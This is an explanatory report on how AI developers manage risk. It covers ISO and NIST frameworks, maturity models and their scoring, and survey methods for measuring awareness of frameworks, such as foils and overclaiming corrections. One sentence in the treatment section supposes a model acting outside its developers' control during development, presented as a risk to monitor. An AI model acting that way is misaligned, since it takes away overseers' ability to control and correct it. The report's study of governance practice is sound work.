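# Risk management maturity in organisations that develop AI systems

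## What risk management maturity means in an AI developer

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how harmful it would be, acting on that judgement, and settling who decides and who checks. Risk management maturity is the degree to which an organisation does this through a set process that it follows and improves. In an immature organisation, people deal with problems as they turn up, and what they learned is lost when they change jobs. A mature organisation looks for problems on a schedule, records what it finds, assigns each risk to a named person and changes its methods when they fail.

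Aviation, nuclear power and finance developed this kind of practice over decades, mostly under regulation, while AI developers started later. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that the safety policies of leading AI companies generally do not build on or cite the risk management literature.

A company with a detailed risk management manual can still miss a dangerous fault that a careful team with no written process might catch, so maturity is not the same as safety. The usual argument for maturity is that a process makes catching faults depend less on luck and on who happens to be involved.

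### The risk management cycle

In 2005 Tzvi Raz and David Hillson reviewed risk management practices across many industries and found that most share five steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, rearrange these into four for AI: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Suppose, for example, a team of forty people is training a language model that writes and runs computer code, and plans to sell access to it.

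The team first goes through published catalogues of AI risks. It removes a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or does not apply, and it records the reason. To find risks the catalogues missed, people inside and outside the company then attack the model without a fixed list of harms to look for, which is known as open-ended red teaming. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that learned nothing dangerous in training but may still become useful for biological weapons once it can take in long documents during use. Last, the team works out how each risk would lead to harm and estimates a probability for each step. For example, a criminal group asks the model to look for flaws in a company's software, the model finds one that the group would have missed, and the group writes malware, gets in and demands money.

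Those estimates mean little until the team has stated its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm over some period. In aviation, the regulator sets this tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI has no such regulator, so the team has to choose a figure itself, preferably after consulting the public and whatever authorities exist.

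The team cannot measure a model's yearly probability of harm directly, so it also picks proxies that it can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking exercises. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attempts to trick the model that succeed. Write R(k, c) for the risk from a model with capability k under controls c, and T for the tolerance. The team must keep R(k, c) ≤ T, so the tolerance and a capability threshold together determine the minimum strength of the controls. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must hold its security at level 3 of a published scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They concede that nobody can yet establish such links with much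 confidence. This is the scheme's main weakness, because R is mostly expert guesswork.

The next step is treatment. If the model passes the capability mark, the team secures the files that contain it, filters requests and answers, trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and checks who its customers are. If these measures fall short of the required control level, Campos and colleagues say development should stop until they reach it. The team then keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release, because a model can do harm while it is still in development, for instance if someone steals it or if it acts outside its developers' control.

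Governance assigns responsibility for managing risks and for checking that work. Each risk has one owner, a senior manager. A separate risk officer advises and challenges the owners but doesn't make the decisions, the board oversees management, and auditors test whether the process works. A regularly updated risk register records each risk's owner, its level before and after treatment, its indicators and the planned actions. This is the structure of a large listed company, and a team of forty would have to combine most of the roles.

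Developers can do much of the risk management work before the main training run. Campos and colleagues recommend this partly because strong security takes a long time to build, and partly because commercial pressure to cut corners grows as a release date approaches.

### Guidance and certificates

Four documents dominate discussion of how an organisation should do this. The most general is the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, which gives guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. According to CIR Magazine's *Long awaited ISO 31000 is released*, the 2018 edition puts more emphasis on top management's responsibility for building risk management into all the organisation's activities, and on revising the process in light of experience. ISO does not intend the guidelines for certification. A new edition had reached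 the committee-draft stage by March 2026.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and, like ISO 31000, is guidance. It keeps the general process and adds objectives and sources of risk particular to AI systems, along with advice for each stage of a system's life.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the one an organisation can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation runs its AI work. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's main annex, on top of clauses that require leadership, a risk assessment, internal review and continual improvement. An accredited body performs the audit, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The audit covers the organisation's way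 of working, so the certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe or, as Dhiman stresses, that it complies with the European Union's AI Act.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of all sizes and sectors. It has four functions. For the example team, Map means working out what the model is for, who might use it and whom it could hurt. Measure means testing for those harms, and Manage means ranking them and acting on them. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture behind the other three, and applies at every stage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that the actions under each function are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered series of steps. No certificate exists for the framework,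 so an organisation that says it follows the framework is relying on its own judgement.

NIST is now revising the framework, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's topic page for AI, *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 2026), still lists the framework under its original name.

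Beyond these four, the term is used more loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents on reducing AI risk. All 13 documents refer to risk management, and the review filed 125 of the measures under it, but found no settled definition. Most definitions include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some add rules and culture, and others add monitoring after release. The review's own risk management category overlaps with others in its scheme, which lists monitoring, risk disclosure and rules for when to halt development under separate headings. A developer that says it "does risk management" may therefore mean a full cycle with a board committee, or a round of red teaming before launch.

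### Ladders of maturity

A maturity model describes an ordered series of levels, and an assessor judges which one an organisation has reached. The idea became established in quality control and software. Philip Crosby's *Quality Is Free* (1979) included a grid of stages for manufacturers, and from the late 1980s the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model for software suppliers. Its five levels were Initial, where success depends on individual heroics, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. They come in this order because a team that works differently each time has no stable process to measure, and without measurements it can only guess whether a change was an improvement.

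David Hillson applied the idea to risk in *Towards a Risk Maturity Model* (1997). His model has four levels. A Naive organisation sees no need to manage risk, a Novice one experiments through a few keen individuals, a Normalised one routinely uses a formal process, and in a Natural one people think about risk in everything they do without prompting. Hillson judged each level by culture, process, experience and application, so a written procedure alone would not raise an organisation's level much.

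Several companies have since built maturity models for AI ethics or responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. Microsoft's has five stages, from Latent to Leading, and a survey of 1,000 organisations also used a five-level model. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) object that such models assume all organisations mature in the same order. Microsoft's model puts senior management's support last, which may be how large corporations change, but in a small company the founder often starts the work. Salesforce's model puts policy before practice, and one start-up told the researchers it feared a poor rating for practices it carried out but had never made company-wide policy. The researchers also point out that technology companies wrote many of these models, and so helped define the standard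 for judging their own industry.

### How the model built on the NIST framework works

Dotan and colleagues took the content of their maturity model from the NIST framework, which lists good practices but gives no way to tell how far an organisation has adopted them. The model adds a questionnaire and a scoring rule to measure this.

The questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics. Each describes something an outsider could in principle verify, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system", rather than a general claim like "our systems are fair". A team still planning its model answers only the first three topics, which cover mapping impacts, documenting requirements and fostering a culture of attention to ethics. It adds measurement, transparency, response plans and mitigation when it starts collecting data and building the model, and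 release checks and monitoring at deployment. An assessor short of time can score the nine topics instead of the individual statements.

For each item the assessor gives a low, medium or high mark on three metrics:

- Coverage is how much of what NIST recommends under that heading the organisation actually does.
- Robustness is how well it does it: regularly, under company-wide policies, with trained people and enough resources, with reviews as conditions change, and with senior management and the main departments involved.
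- Input diversity is how wide a range of people, inside and outside, the organisation listens to.

A low mark counts as one point, a medium mark as two and a high mark as three. A total of 3 gives a score of 1, a total of 4 or 5 gives a 2, 6 or 7 gives a 3, 8 gives a 4 and 9 gives a 5. One low mark therefore limits the score to 3, even if the other two marks are high. Of the 27 possible combinations of marks, 22 give a score of 2 or 3, so quite different organisations can get the same score. The assessor must also write down the evidence for each score, and these comments may well be more useful than the scores.

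The team with the coding model could score at different levels on the topic "Measuring risk". At a low level, an engineer runs some hacking exercises in the week before release because a colleague suggested it. The results stay in a chat thread, and nobody looks at privacy or bias. All three marks are low, so the score is 1. At a middle level, the team follows a written procedure to test for security, privacy and bias before every major release, and keeps the results where others can find them. It also asks a few customers what worries them. But it never checks whether the tests still measure anything useful, and the people who set the release date do not see the results. All three marks are medium, so the score is 3.

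A team that scores a 5 covers nearly everything in the topic, including how well its own measurements work. Trained staff have the time and computing power to do this work, and they repeat the tests when the model or its uses change. Senior managers get the results and have delayed a release because of them. Outside security researchers, customers and civil society groups help choose what the team tests for.

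The assessor can then average the scores by NIST function or by theme, such as privacy or security, which is more informative than a single total. Dotan and colleagues interpret strong Govern scores with weak scores everywhere else as a possible sign of ethics washing, where a company writes policies but largely fails to carry them out. Strong Govern and Manage scores with weak Map and Measure scores suggest that a company is treating risks it does not understand. The model allows a company to develop strong Govern scores first, as a large corporation may, or last, as a small firm may.

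The model's scores are not yet strict measurements. The researchers tried it out with a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, and they expect different assessors to give widely different scores for the same evidence. They call this subjectivity a feature because the model is meant to structure a discussion about improvement. They may be right about that use, but the subjectivity is a serious defect if the scores are used to rank developers against each other.

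### Kinds of developer, and the trouble with research

The phrase "AI developer" covers organisations with little in common. A frontier laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains the most capable general models and sells access to them. It has security staff, lawyers and usually a frontier safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A public research institute runs on government money, often works on the government's priorities, and publishes much of what it makes. A university group may be one professor and six doctoral students. A product company adds AI to something it already sells, such as a language test. Many other firms build on models that others trained. They control the application but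 cannot inspect the training, so part of their risk management is asking their supplier questions.

Standard risk processes suit the product company best. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an organisation must first state its objectives. A company with a language test can do that in an afternoon. A research group often cannot, because it may set out to see whether a training method works and, within months, drop that question to study a side effect that looked more interesting. It may have no product, customer or release date around which to schedule a check, and it loses the student who knows the system best when that student graduates. Its output is a paper, some code and perhaps a set of model files that anyone can download, after which the group has no practical way to monitor use or withdraw the model.

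The mismatch also affects the scoring. An assessor marks a statement as not applicable when a system has not reached the relevant stage, so the average for a group that never deploys anything covers only part of the questionnaire. A score of 3 for that group therefore does not measure the same thing as a 3 for a product company.

Research is still in scope. If harm can occur during training, as Campos and colleagues argue, a laboratory that never sells anything still has risks to manage. Some of the method also works for research. For the first topic in the questionnaire, a team writes down a system's goals, scope, methods and possible harms, which a doctoral student could do for an experiment in an hour. The parts of the method that rely on answers still being true in six months work poorly for research.

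### Documents, practice and outcomes

A maturity score might measure what an organisation has written, what its people do, or how much harm results. An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Dotan and colleagues used documents alone to compare how OpenAI and Duolingo measured risk. They looked at OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, a text of about 1,200 words from April 2023, and Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test. OpenAI's text got low marks for coverage and robustness. It addressed performance and privacy but left out fairness and intellectual property, and it had too little detail to establish that any process was regular or well resourced. Duolingo's got a high mark for coverage. In December 2023, however, OpenAI published a 27-page framework for catastrophic risks, in which the same researchers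 found plans for a high degree of robustness in that one area. An assessor's view of OpenAI would therefore have depended on which text they read, and neither text would have shown them what its engineers did day to day.

Practice is harder to see because the assessor needs access to records and to people, who may have reasons to describe their work favourably. The questionnaire is meant to assess practice, since its statements describe activities, but it can do so only as far as the assessor's evidence allows.

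Dotan and colleagues chose not to score outcomes in the model, such as whether a company's systems are fair or safe. NIST makes the same choice, and the meaning of a word like "fair" depends on the setting. Dotan and colleagues accept the drawback that a company can learn to score well while its systems continue to do harm. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, and add that direct measures of harm have the same problem.

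For the most severe risks, outcomes would be a poor guide to how well a developer manages risk, even if everyone reported them honestly. Suppose a developer sets its tolerance at a 1% chance of a major disaster per year. If it keeps to that, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If its true risk is five times as high, it still has about a 60% chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had stayed within its tolerance.

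## How awareness of risk frameworks is measured by asking people

Because ten years without a disaster prove little, and outsiders seldom see a developer's internal records, the easiest remaining evidence to collect is people's answers to surveys. A researcher sends out a questionnaire and reports the percentage of respondents who say they know ISO 31000 or the NIST framework. That percentage depends on how the question is worded and who chooses to reply, and the resulting error can be larger than the effect the researcher is looking for.

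### What each question captures

Awareness means having heard of a framework, knowledge means being able to explain or apply it, and practice means using it at work. People can have one without the others. An engineer may update a risk register every month without knowing that the template follows ISO 31000, and a survey that measured only awareness would classify that engineer as ignorant of risk management.

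The easiest question is whether someone has heard of something. For its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), the market research firm Fifth Quadrant told 413 people who shape AI strategy in Australian organisations that a federal department had developed a set of AI ethics principles. It then asked whether they had known about the principles before the survey, and 67% said yes. QuestionPro, which sells survey software, calls this aided awareness, because the respondent only has to recognise a name in the prompt. This kind of question usually gives the highest figures and measures only recognition.

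An unprompted question, such as "Which frameworks for managing AI risk can you name?", requires respondents to recall a name from memory, so false claims are much less likely. It underestimates how many people would recognise a framework, since many who have seen the NIST framework could not name it on demand. The unprompted question has to come before any list of frameworks, because the list would give away the answers.

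Many questionnaires ask people to rate their familiarity. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) used a scale from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Such a rating measures people's opinion of their own knowledge, which can differ greatly from what they actually know. Paulhus and Harms (2004) report that correlations between self-rated intelligence and test scores rarely exceed .25 among students or .40 in the general population, and a correlation of .40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in scores. People may judge their grasp of a specific document more accurately than they judge their intelligence, but a researcher would have to check that.

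Asking whether someone used a framework in the past year measures practice more closely than asking whether they are aware of it. The time limit excludes use in a training course five years ago, but "used" can still mean anything from running a full assessment to copying a heading.

The only direct way to test knowledge of a framework is to ask people to explain it or apply it to a case. A researcher might ask what the Map function involves, or what a team should do when a model passes a capability threshold a week before release. But someone has to mark the answers against a key, some respondents give up when they see an empty text box, and anyone taking the survey online can look up the answer or ask a chatbot. Perhaps for these reasons, surveys tend to use tick boxes.

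### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Tick boxes encourage overclaiming, which means saying you know something you don't. Phillips and Clancy detected it in a 1972 consumer survey by asking people how familiar they were with items that did not exist. The remedy is still to put an invented item, called a foil, in the list and count how many people claim to know it.

Paulhus and colleagues developed a questionnaire with 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names and physical sciences. Three of every fifteen items are plausible inventions. They score each person on accuracy, which is how well the person tells real items from invented ones, and bias, which is how readily the person claims to know items, whether real or invented. In a pilot with 44 students, accuracy correlated .48 with scores on an IQ test, while bias correlated .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought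 they were.

Students who overclaimed in one category tended to do so in the others, and bias scores measured eight weeks apart correlated at .80. The sample was small, but the results suggest that when someone claims to know an invented framework, their other answers should be doubted too. In a later study, the bias measure stayed valid when the researchers warned people that some items were invented, so a survey of AI researchers could include invented frameworks without deceiving anyone.

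Groups overclaim at different rates, which can distort comparisons between them. Jerrim, Parker and Shure, in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, studied more than 40,000 teenagers in nine English-speaking countries who rated their knowledge of three invented mathematical concepts, such as "declarative fraction". Overclaiming differed substantially between countries, between boys and girls, and between social classes. If managers in AI companies overclaim more than engineers do, a survey without a foil can make managers appear to know more about risk frameworks even when they don't.

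Survey questions about whether people use a framework also need foils (made-up names), because respondents may falsely claim use as well as awareness. In Research World's *Brand awareness is a CMO's most important metric*, a market researcher describes a 2024 project on a brand that was not available in China. Far more Chinese consumers than expected claimed to know the brand, and a notable share said they bought it.

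People can claim to know a framework that doesn't exist without lying. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that a feeling of knowing, or of being an expert, may produce both. A machine learning engineer who has dealt with ISO 9001 and ISO 27001 could sincerely believe they recognise an invented ISO number.

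Weaver and Prelec (2013) tried to change the incentive instead, by testing a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. A third of the items in their recognition questionnaires were foils, and the method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. The method is probably too elaborate for a ten-minute survey of busy engineers, who would have to make a prediction for every item and care about their score.

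### Correcting for false claims

A foil also lets the researcher estimate how many people really know the genuine item. Write p for the share who claim to know a real framework, f for the share who claim to know an invented one, and t for the share who truly know the real one. Assume that everyone who knows it says so, and that the rest claim it falsely at the rate f. Then

p = t + (1 − t)f, which gives t = (p − f)/(1 − f).

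If 60% of respondents claim to know the real framework and 20% claim to know the invented one, the estimated share who know the real framework is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 50%. Out of 100 respondents, 50 would know the framework, and 10 of the other 50, or 20%, would falsely claim to know it.

The correction changes the estimate most for obscure frameworks. If 25% of respondents claim to know the real framework and 20% claim to know the invented one, the estimate drops to about 6%, so roughly three quarters of the claims to know the real one are false. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents and the original figures of 60% and 20%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points either way to about 13, assuming that answers to the two items are independent.

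The correction is accurate only if people who do not know the real framework claim to know it as often as they claim to know the foil. Hardly anyone will claim to know a foil with an odd name, so the correction will be too small. If the foil's name is one digit away from that of a real standard, some people will misread it and claim to know it, and the correction will be too large.

Language testers have examined this assumption because they use invented words to detect learners who exaggerate their vocabulary. Zhang, Liu and Ai (2020), in *Pseudowords and guessing in the Yes/No format vocabulary test*, gave 105 university students a yes/no test, a translation task and a multiple-choice test. When the invented words resembled the real ones, students' claims to know them correlated above .80 with guessing on real words, which supports the assumption in such cases.

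Stubbe and Stewart (2012) wrote that earlier research had found little evidence that the formulas for scoring yes/no vocabulary tests work. On Lognostics, a website for vocabulary tests, the test designer Paul Meara concedes that the formula behind the 1992 tests made incorrect mathematical assumptions and penalised errors very harshly when a learner had said yes to few words. These formulas score one learner on many words, whereas an awareness survey combines many people's answers about one framework. Combining answers evens out individual differences, but the result still depends on the foil if there is only one, so a researcher should use several.

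*Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* sets out a model for memory tests that leads to a different formula. The model assumes that people who know the real item can also tell that the foil is false. Only people who don't know the real item then claim the foil, at a guessing rate g, so f = (1 − t)g and p = t + (1 − t)g. Subtracting f from p gives t = p − f, or 40% in the example instead of 50%.

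Which formula is better depends on who is answering. An ISO auditor would probably spot an invented standard, while a student who once heard of the NIST framework in a lecture probably would not. A careful report would therefore give the figures from both formulas.

### Other errors and their remedies

Foils do little to detect people who know a framework but exaggerate how often they use it. Psychologists use the term "social desirability" for the tendency to give answers that look good. One remedy is a separate set of questions meant to identify people who flatter themselves, but Paulhus and colleagues point out that if someone denies ever swearing, a researcher cannot tell whether the denial is honest.

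A better remedy may be to hide the purpose of the question. *Over-Reporting in Handwashing Self-Reports* compared direct questions about handwashing with a covert method based on people's accounts of their routines. The covert method cut average over-reporting by about two thirds for stool-related handwashing and by more than half for food-related handwashing. But individual errors varied more, so only the group average became more accurate. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers to list everything they did between the end of their last training run and the release, then count how many mention assessing a risk.

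Non-response can distort the results more than either kind of exaggeration. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 people and 8% reply. Of those 80, 40% know the framework, because people who care about risk are more likely to open an email about it. Of the 920 who didn't reply, 20% know it. True awareness is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 20%, or 21.6%, so the survey's figure of 40% is nearly twice the true one. A larger mailing with the same response rate would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

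Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the data in this example show only that awareness is between 3.2% and 95.2%. The most useful remedy is to pick some non-respondents at random and keep asking them a single question until most answer. Giving the survey a dull, general title also helps.

Weighting is more common. Fifth Quadrant's sample for the *Responsible AI Index 2022* had too many technology and telecommunications companies, so the firm weighted it to match the previous year's industry mix. This corrects the balance between industries, but it doesn't correct the bias within an industry if companies more interested in the subject are more likely to respond.

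Some respondents answer in good faith about practices they cannot observe. A chief executive who knows that a policy exists may not know whether engineers follow it, and an engineer may know about only one team. The survey that applied a five-level maturity model to 1,000 organisations questioned only executives. In Fifth Quadrant's 2025 sample, 20% of respondents were chief information or technology officers, 18% were general managers or directors, and 5% headed AI governance, risk or ethics. Researchers can ask people at different levels of one organisation the same questions and treat disagreement as a finding.

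Unclear terms make survey answers hard to interpret, even when respondents know the facts. For its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), Fifth Quadrant asked organisations which AI standards or guidelines they had "in place". About a third chose ISO's AI management system standard and 17% chose the NIST framework. Being "in place" could mean holding a certificate, having a policy that cites the standard, or keeping a copy on a shared drive, and the list included no made-up standard to detect false claims. Respondents also rated their performance on "comprehensive and documented risk management processes, including regular impact assessments and mitigation strategies", so a single rating covered several practices. A question about one action at one time would be clearer, such as whether the team wrote down possible harms before its last training run. Trial interviews, in which people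 explain a question in their own words, can catch the worst wording before the survey goes out.

Finally, a question may lack a "don't know" option. The 2024 question about the government's ethics principles offered only yes or no, so managers who only vaguely remembered the principles had to choose one. Yes was probably the more comfortable answer, because the wording made clear that the principles existed and who wrote them. If a "don't know" option is added, some people will tick it to save effort, and researchers should report it separately from "no".

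Fifth Quadrant took the 67% as a sign that the department's promotion of the principles was having a significant impact. The department sponsored the research, and the figure was down from 70% in 2022.

### Self-ratings beside a measured score

Several surveys of organisations have tried to check self-ratings against a score. Paulhus and colleagues describe the general method as comparing what people say about themselves with a credible outside criterion, such as exam grades or video recordings of their behaviour. The surveys' check is weaker because their "measured" score comes from the same person's answers to more detailed questions in the same questionnaire.

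The consulting firm BCG published one such comparison, *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*, in 2021. BCG sells advice on AI, so it had a commercial interest in finding that companies had further to go. Its data science unit, BCG GAMMA, surveyed 1,034 organisations that were applying AI and had at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. One manager or executive from each organisation rated its responsible AI programme on a four-step scale; 35% said it was fully implemented and 52% said partially. The same person then answered 21 questions about what the organisation had done. BCG used the answers to sort the organisations into four groups: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%).

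BCG concluded that about 55% of organisations were less advanced than they believed, but it did not explain how it matched the two scales. Organisations that wrongly claimed full implementation account for about 19 of the 55 percentage points, and the lagging group could account for at most another 14. BCG must therefore have counted as overestimating themselves many organisations that said "partially implemented" and landed in the developing group, although those two descriptions agree in ordinary English. BCG's other finding is more reliable: 54% of the organisations that claimed full implementation gave detailed answers that did not support the claim.

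The Australian Responsible AI Index allows a longer comparison because Fifth Quadrant has run it since 2021. According to a briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) released under freedom of information law, the firm launched the 2022 edition in partnership with the insurer IAG and the toll-road operator Transurban. The Australian government sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions through its National AI Centre, as well as the online self-assessment tool that supplied the 2026 results. In 2025, two thirds of respondents used AI systems from outside vendors and about a third built their own. Most respondents come from ordinary companies, so the index provides little evidence about frontier laboratories.

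| Results | Who answered | Self-rating (out of 10) | Index score (out of 100) | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 439 from an online panel | 7.8 | 62 | Three quarters self-ratings, one quarter a tally of 13 actions |
| 2024 | 413 from an online panel | 7.4 | 44 | 38 practices, with half marks for plans |
| 2025 | 418 from an online panel | 7.4 | 43 | 45 practices, with half marks for plans |
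| 2026 | Nearly 250 users of the self-assessment tool | 5.9 | 44 | Same scoring as 2025 |

Fifth Quadrant changed the scoring, so the drop from 62 in 2022 to 44 in 2024 is not evidence of decline. In 2022 it added the tally of actions to correct for people who rated themselves too highly, but the tally made up only a quarter of the score. On average, 23% of respondents had taken each of the 13 actions, so a score based only on actions would have been about 23. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, reported that 82% of businesses believed they practised responsible AI, but fewer than 24% had concrete measures in place.

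The later scores are based on specific practices, which is an improvement, but giving half marks for plans is generous. An organisation that had done nothing and planned to do everything would score 50, which would put it in Fifth Quadrant's "Implementing" segment.

In 2024, Fifth Quadrant reported that on average 78% of respondents agreed with flattering statements about their organisation, while 29% had implemented the practices paired with those statements, a gap of 49 percentage points. The statements and practices do not match exactly. For example, one pair compares agreement that leaders can be held accountable with having clearly designated roles for responsible AI, and a company could truthfully report the first without the second. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) includes a closer match, reporting that 58% were highly confident in their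 human control of AI systems and 23% had put specific oversight and control measures in place.

In the 2025 results, apparent overconfidence was greatest in the lowest segment, where organisations scored 16 out of 100 on average but rated their capability at 6.5 out of 10. Organisations in the two middle segments, which made up 71% of the sample, scored 37 and 57 and rated themselves at 7.3 and 7.9. Those in the highest segment scored 81 and rated themselves at 8.0. Self-ratings rose far less than scores, so the overconfidence shrank with each step up and disappeared only in the top segment.

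For 2026, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average self-rating of 5.9 out of 10 and a score of 44 out of 100, and concludes that organisations "are not overstating their progress". Even if the two scales are comparable, the self-rating is still 15 points higher than the score. That gap is about half the 2025 gap, entirely because the self-rating fell.

The most likely explanation is a change in who answered. The earlier respondents belonged to a commercial panel and completed a survey they had been sent. Those in 2026 sought out a diagnostic tool, presumably because they suspected that their organisation had gaps, and they had a reason to be candid because the tool gives each user a tailored report. The two groups look quite different, although Fifth Quadrant takes their near-identical average scores of 43 and 44 as a sign that the score is a fair national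 reading. The lowest segment held 17% of the panel and 31% of the tool's users, and 28% of the panel had engaged business leaders on responsible AI, compared with 53% of the tool's users.

Wording may also have contributed, because the 2025 panel rated its capability to "design and build" a responsible AI system, whereas Fifth Quadrant describes the 2026 rating as measuring the ability to use AI responsibly. Organisations may also have become more realistic over the year, but because the samples differ, this effect can't be separated from the other causes. Question order is a less likely explanation, because the numbering of the 2025 questionnaire suggests that the panel also rated itself after going through the list of practices.

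A small gap between the rating and the practices ticked would not show that the answers are accurate. Someone who overclaims will tend to give too high a rating and tick too many practices, so the two can agree even when both are inflated. Fifth Quadrant could find out how often people overclaim by adding a few invented practices to its list of 45.

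## What AI researchers say they know about risk and risk frameworks

Surveys of individual AI researchers have mostly measured how worried they are about AI, which ideas from safety research they recognise, or what they think laboratories should do. Fewer have measured what they know about risk management, and a researcher can be very worried about AI without knowing any risk frameworks.

### Awareness of frameworks

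The closest study to this question, *Investigating Responsible AI for Scientific Research* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023), took place inside a scientific research organisation that develops and deploys AI. It combined a survey with in-depth interviews of selected people from AI projects. The researchers found limited awareness of the available AI ethics frameworks and gaps in knowledge of ethical, responsible and inclusive AI. They also concluded that people underestimated AI's ethical risks, which the researchers consider greatest where guidelines and governance are missing.

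The abstract gives no figures for these gaps, which come from a single organisation, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The conclusion that risks are underestimated also depends on the authors' own view of how large those risks are.

An ethics framework typically lists principles such as fairness and transparency, whereas a risk framework such as ISO 31000 or NIST's describes how to manage risk. A scientist who has never seen an AI ethics framework may still have kept a risk register for a chemistry laboratory. But people who haven't come across the ethics frameworks written for their field probably haven't come across NIST's framework either, though this is a guess.

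One survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), did mention two risk frameworks by name. Of the 92 leading experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, with "I don't know" as an option. AGI labs here are companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

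One statement was that these companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, "e.g. the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 31000". Enterprise risk management means managing all of an organisation's risks together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. Thirteen of the 51 experts answered "I don't know", the highest rate for any of the 50 statements. Another 29 agreed, six neither agreed nor disagreed, and three disagreed.

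Schuett and colleagues think that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management is. They suspect that many did not know the two frameworks either, and they regret not describing the concept more accessibly. The other results are consistent with this explanation. Fifty of the 51 experts agreed that companies should assess the risks of powerful models before releasing them, which is a central part of what both frameworks recommend, and nobody answered "I don't know". Nobody gave that answer about an internal audit team either, and only about one in ten did about a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. The survey briefly explained those three terms, but for enterprise risk management it only named the two frameworks as examples.

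Some respondents may have answered "I don't know" to the enterprise risk management statement because it named particular standards. A similarly worded statement said that companies should comply with information security standards, and gave ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as examples. Seven of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know" to that one, more than for most statements but about half as many as for enterprise risk management. The authors suggest that the examples in both statements may have been too specific.

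Respondents were not asked to explain their answers, so other readings are possible. An expert might know ISO 31000 thoroughly and still be unsure whether it suits a company that trains frontier models. The statement also said that companies should tailor the framework to AGI and focus mainly on their impact on society, and a respondent might have doubted either point. NIST had also published its framework only three months earlier.

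The 26% could also understate unfamiliarity. People can easily agree that a company should have a risk management framework without having read one, so some of the 29 who agreed may have known no more than the 13 who said they did not know.

If this reading is right, the result is striking because the respondents were chosen for their knowledge of AI safety and governance. They included Anthony Barrett, who has written about adapting the NIST framework to advanced AI. An ordinary machine learning researcher has much less reason to know these documents. Respondents from AI companies were also the least enthusiastic group about enterprise risk management, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.4 for academics and 1.1 for civil society, although they were the most supportive group across all 50 statements. The low score could easily be chance, since there were about 25 company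 respondents and far fewer in each of the other groups, and the survey found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers whether they know NIST's framework, ISO's standards or their own employer's frontier safety framework. Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey named the first two, but it asked what organisations had in place.

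AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for employees in AI, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. It includes trivia that only insiders should know, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report.

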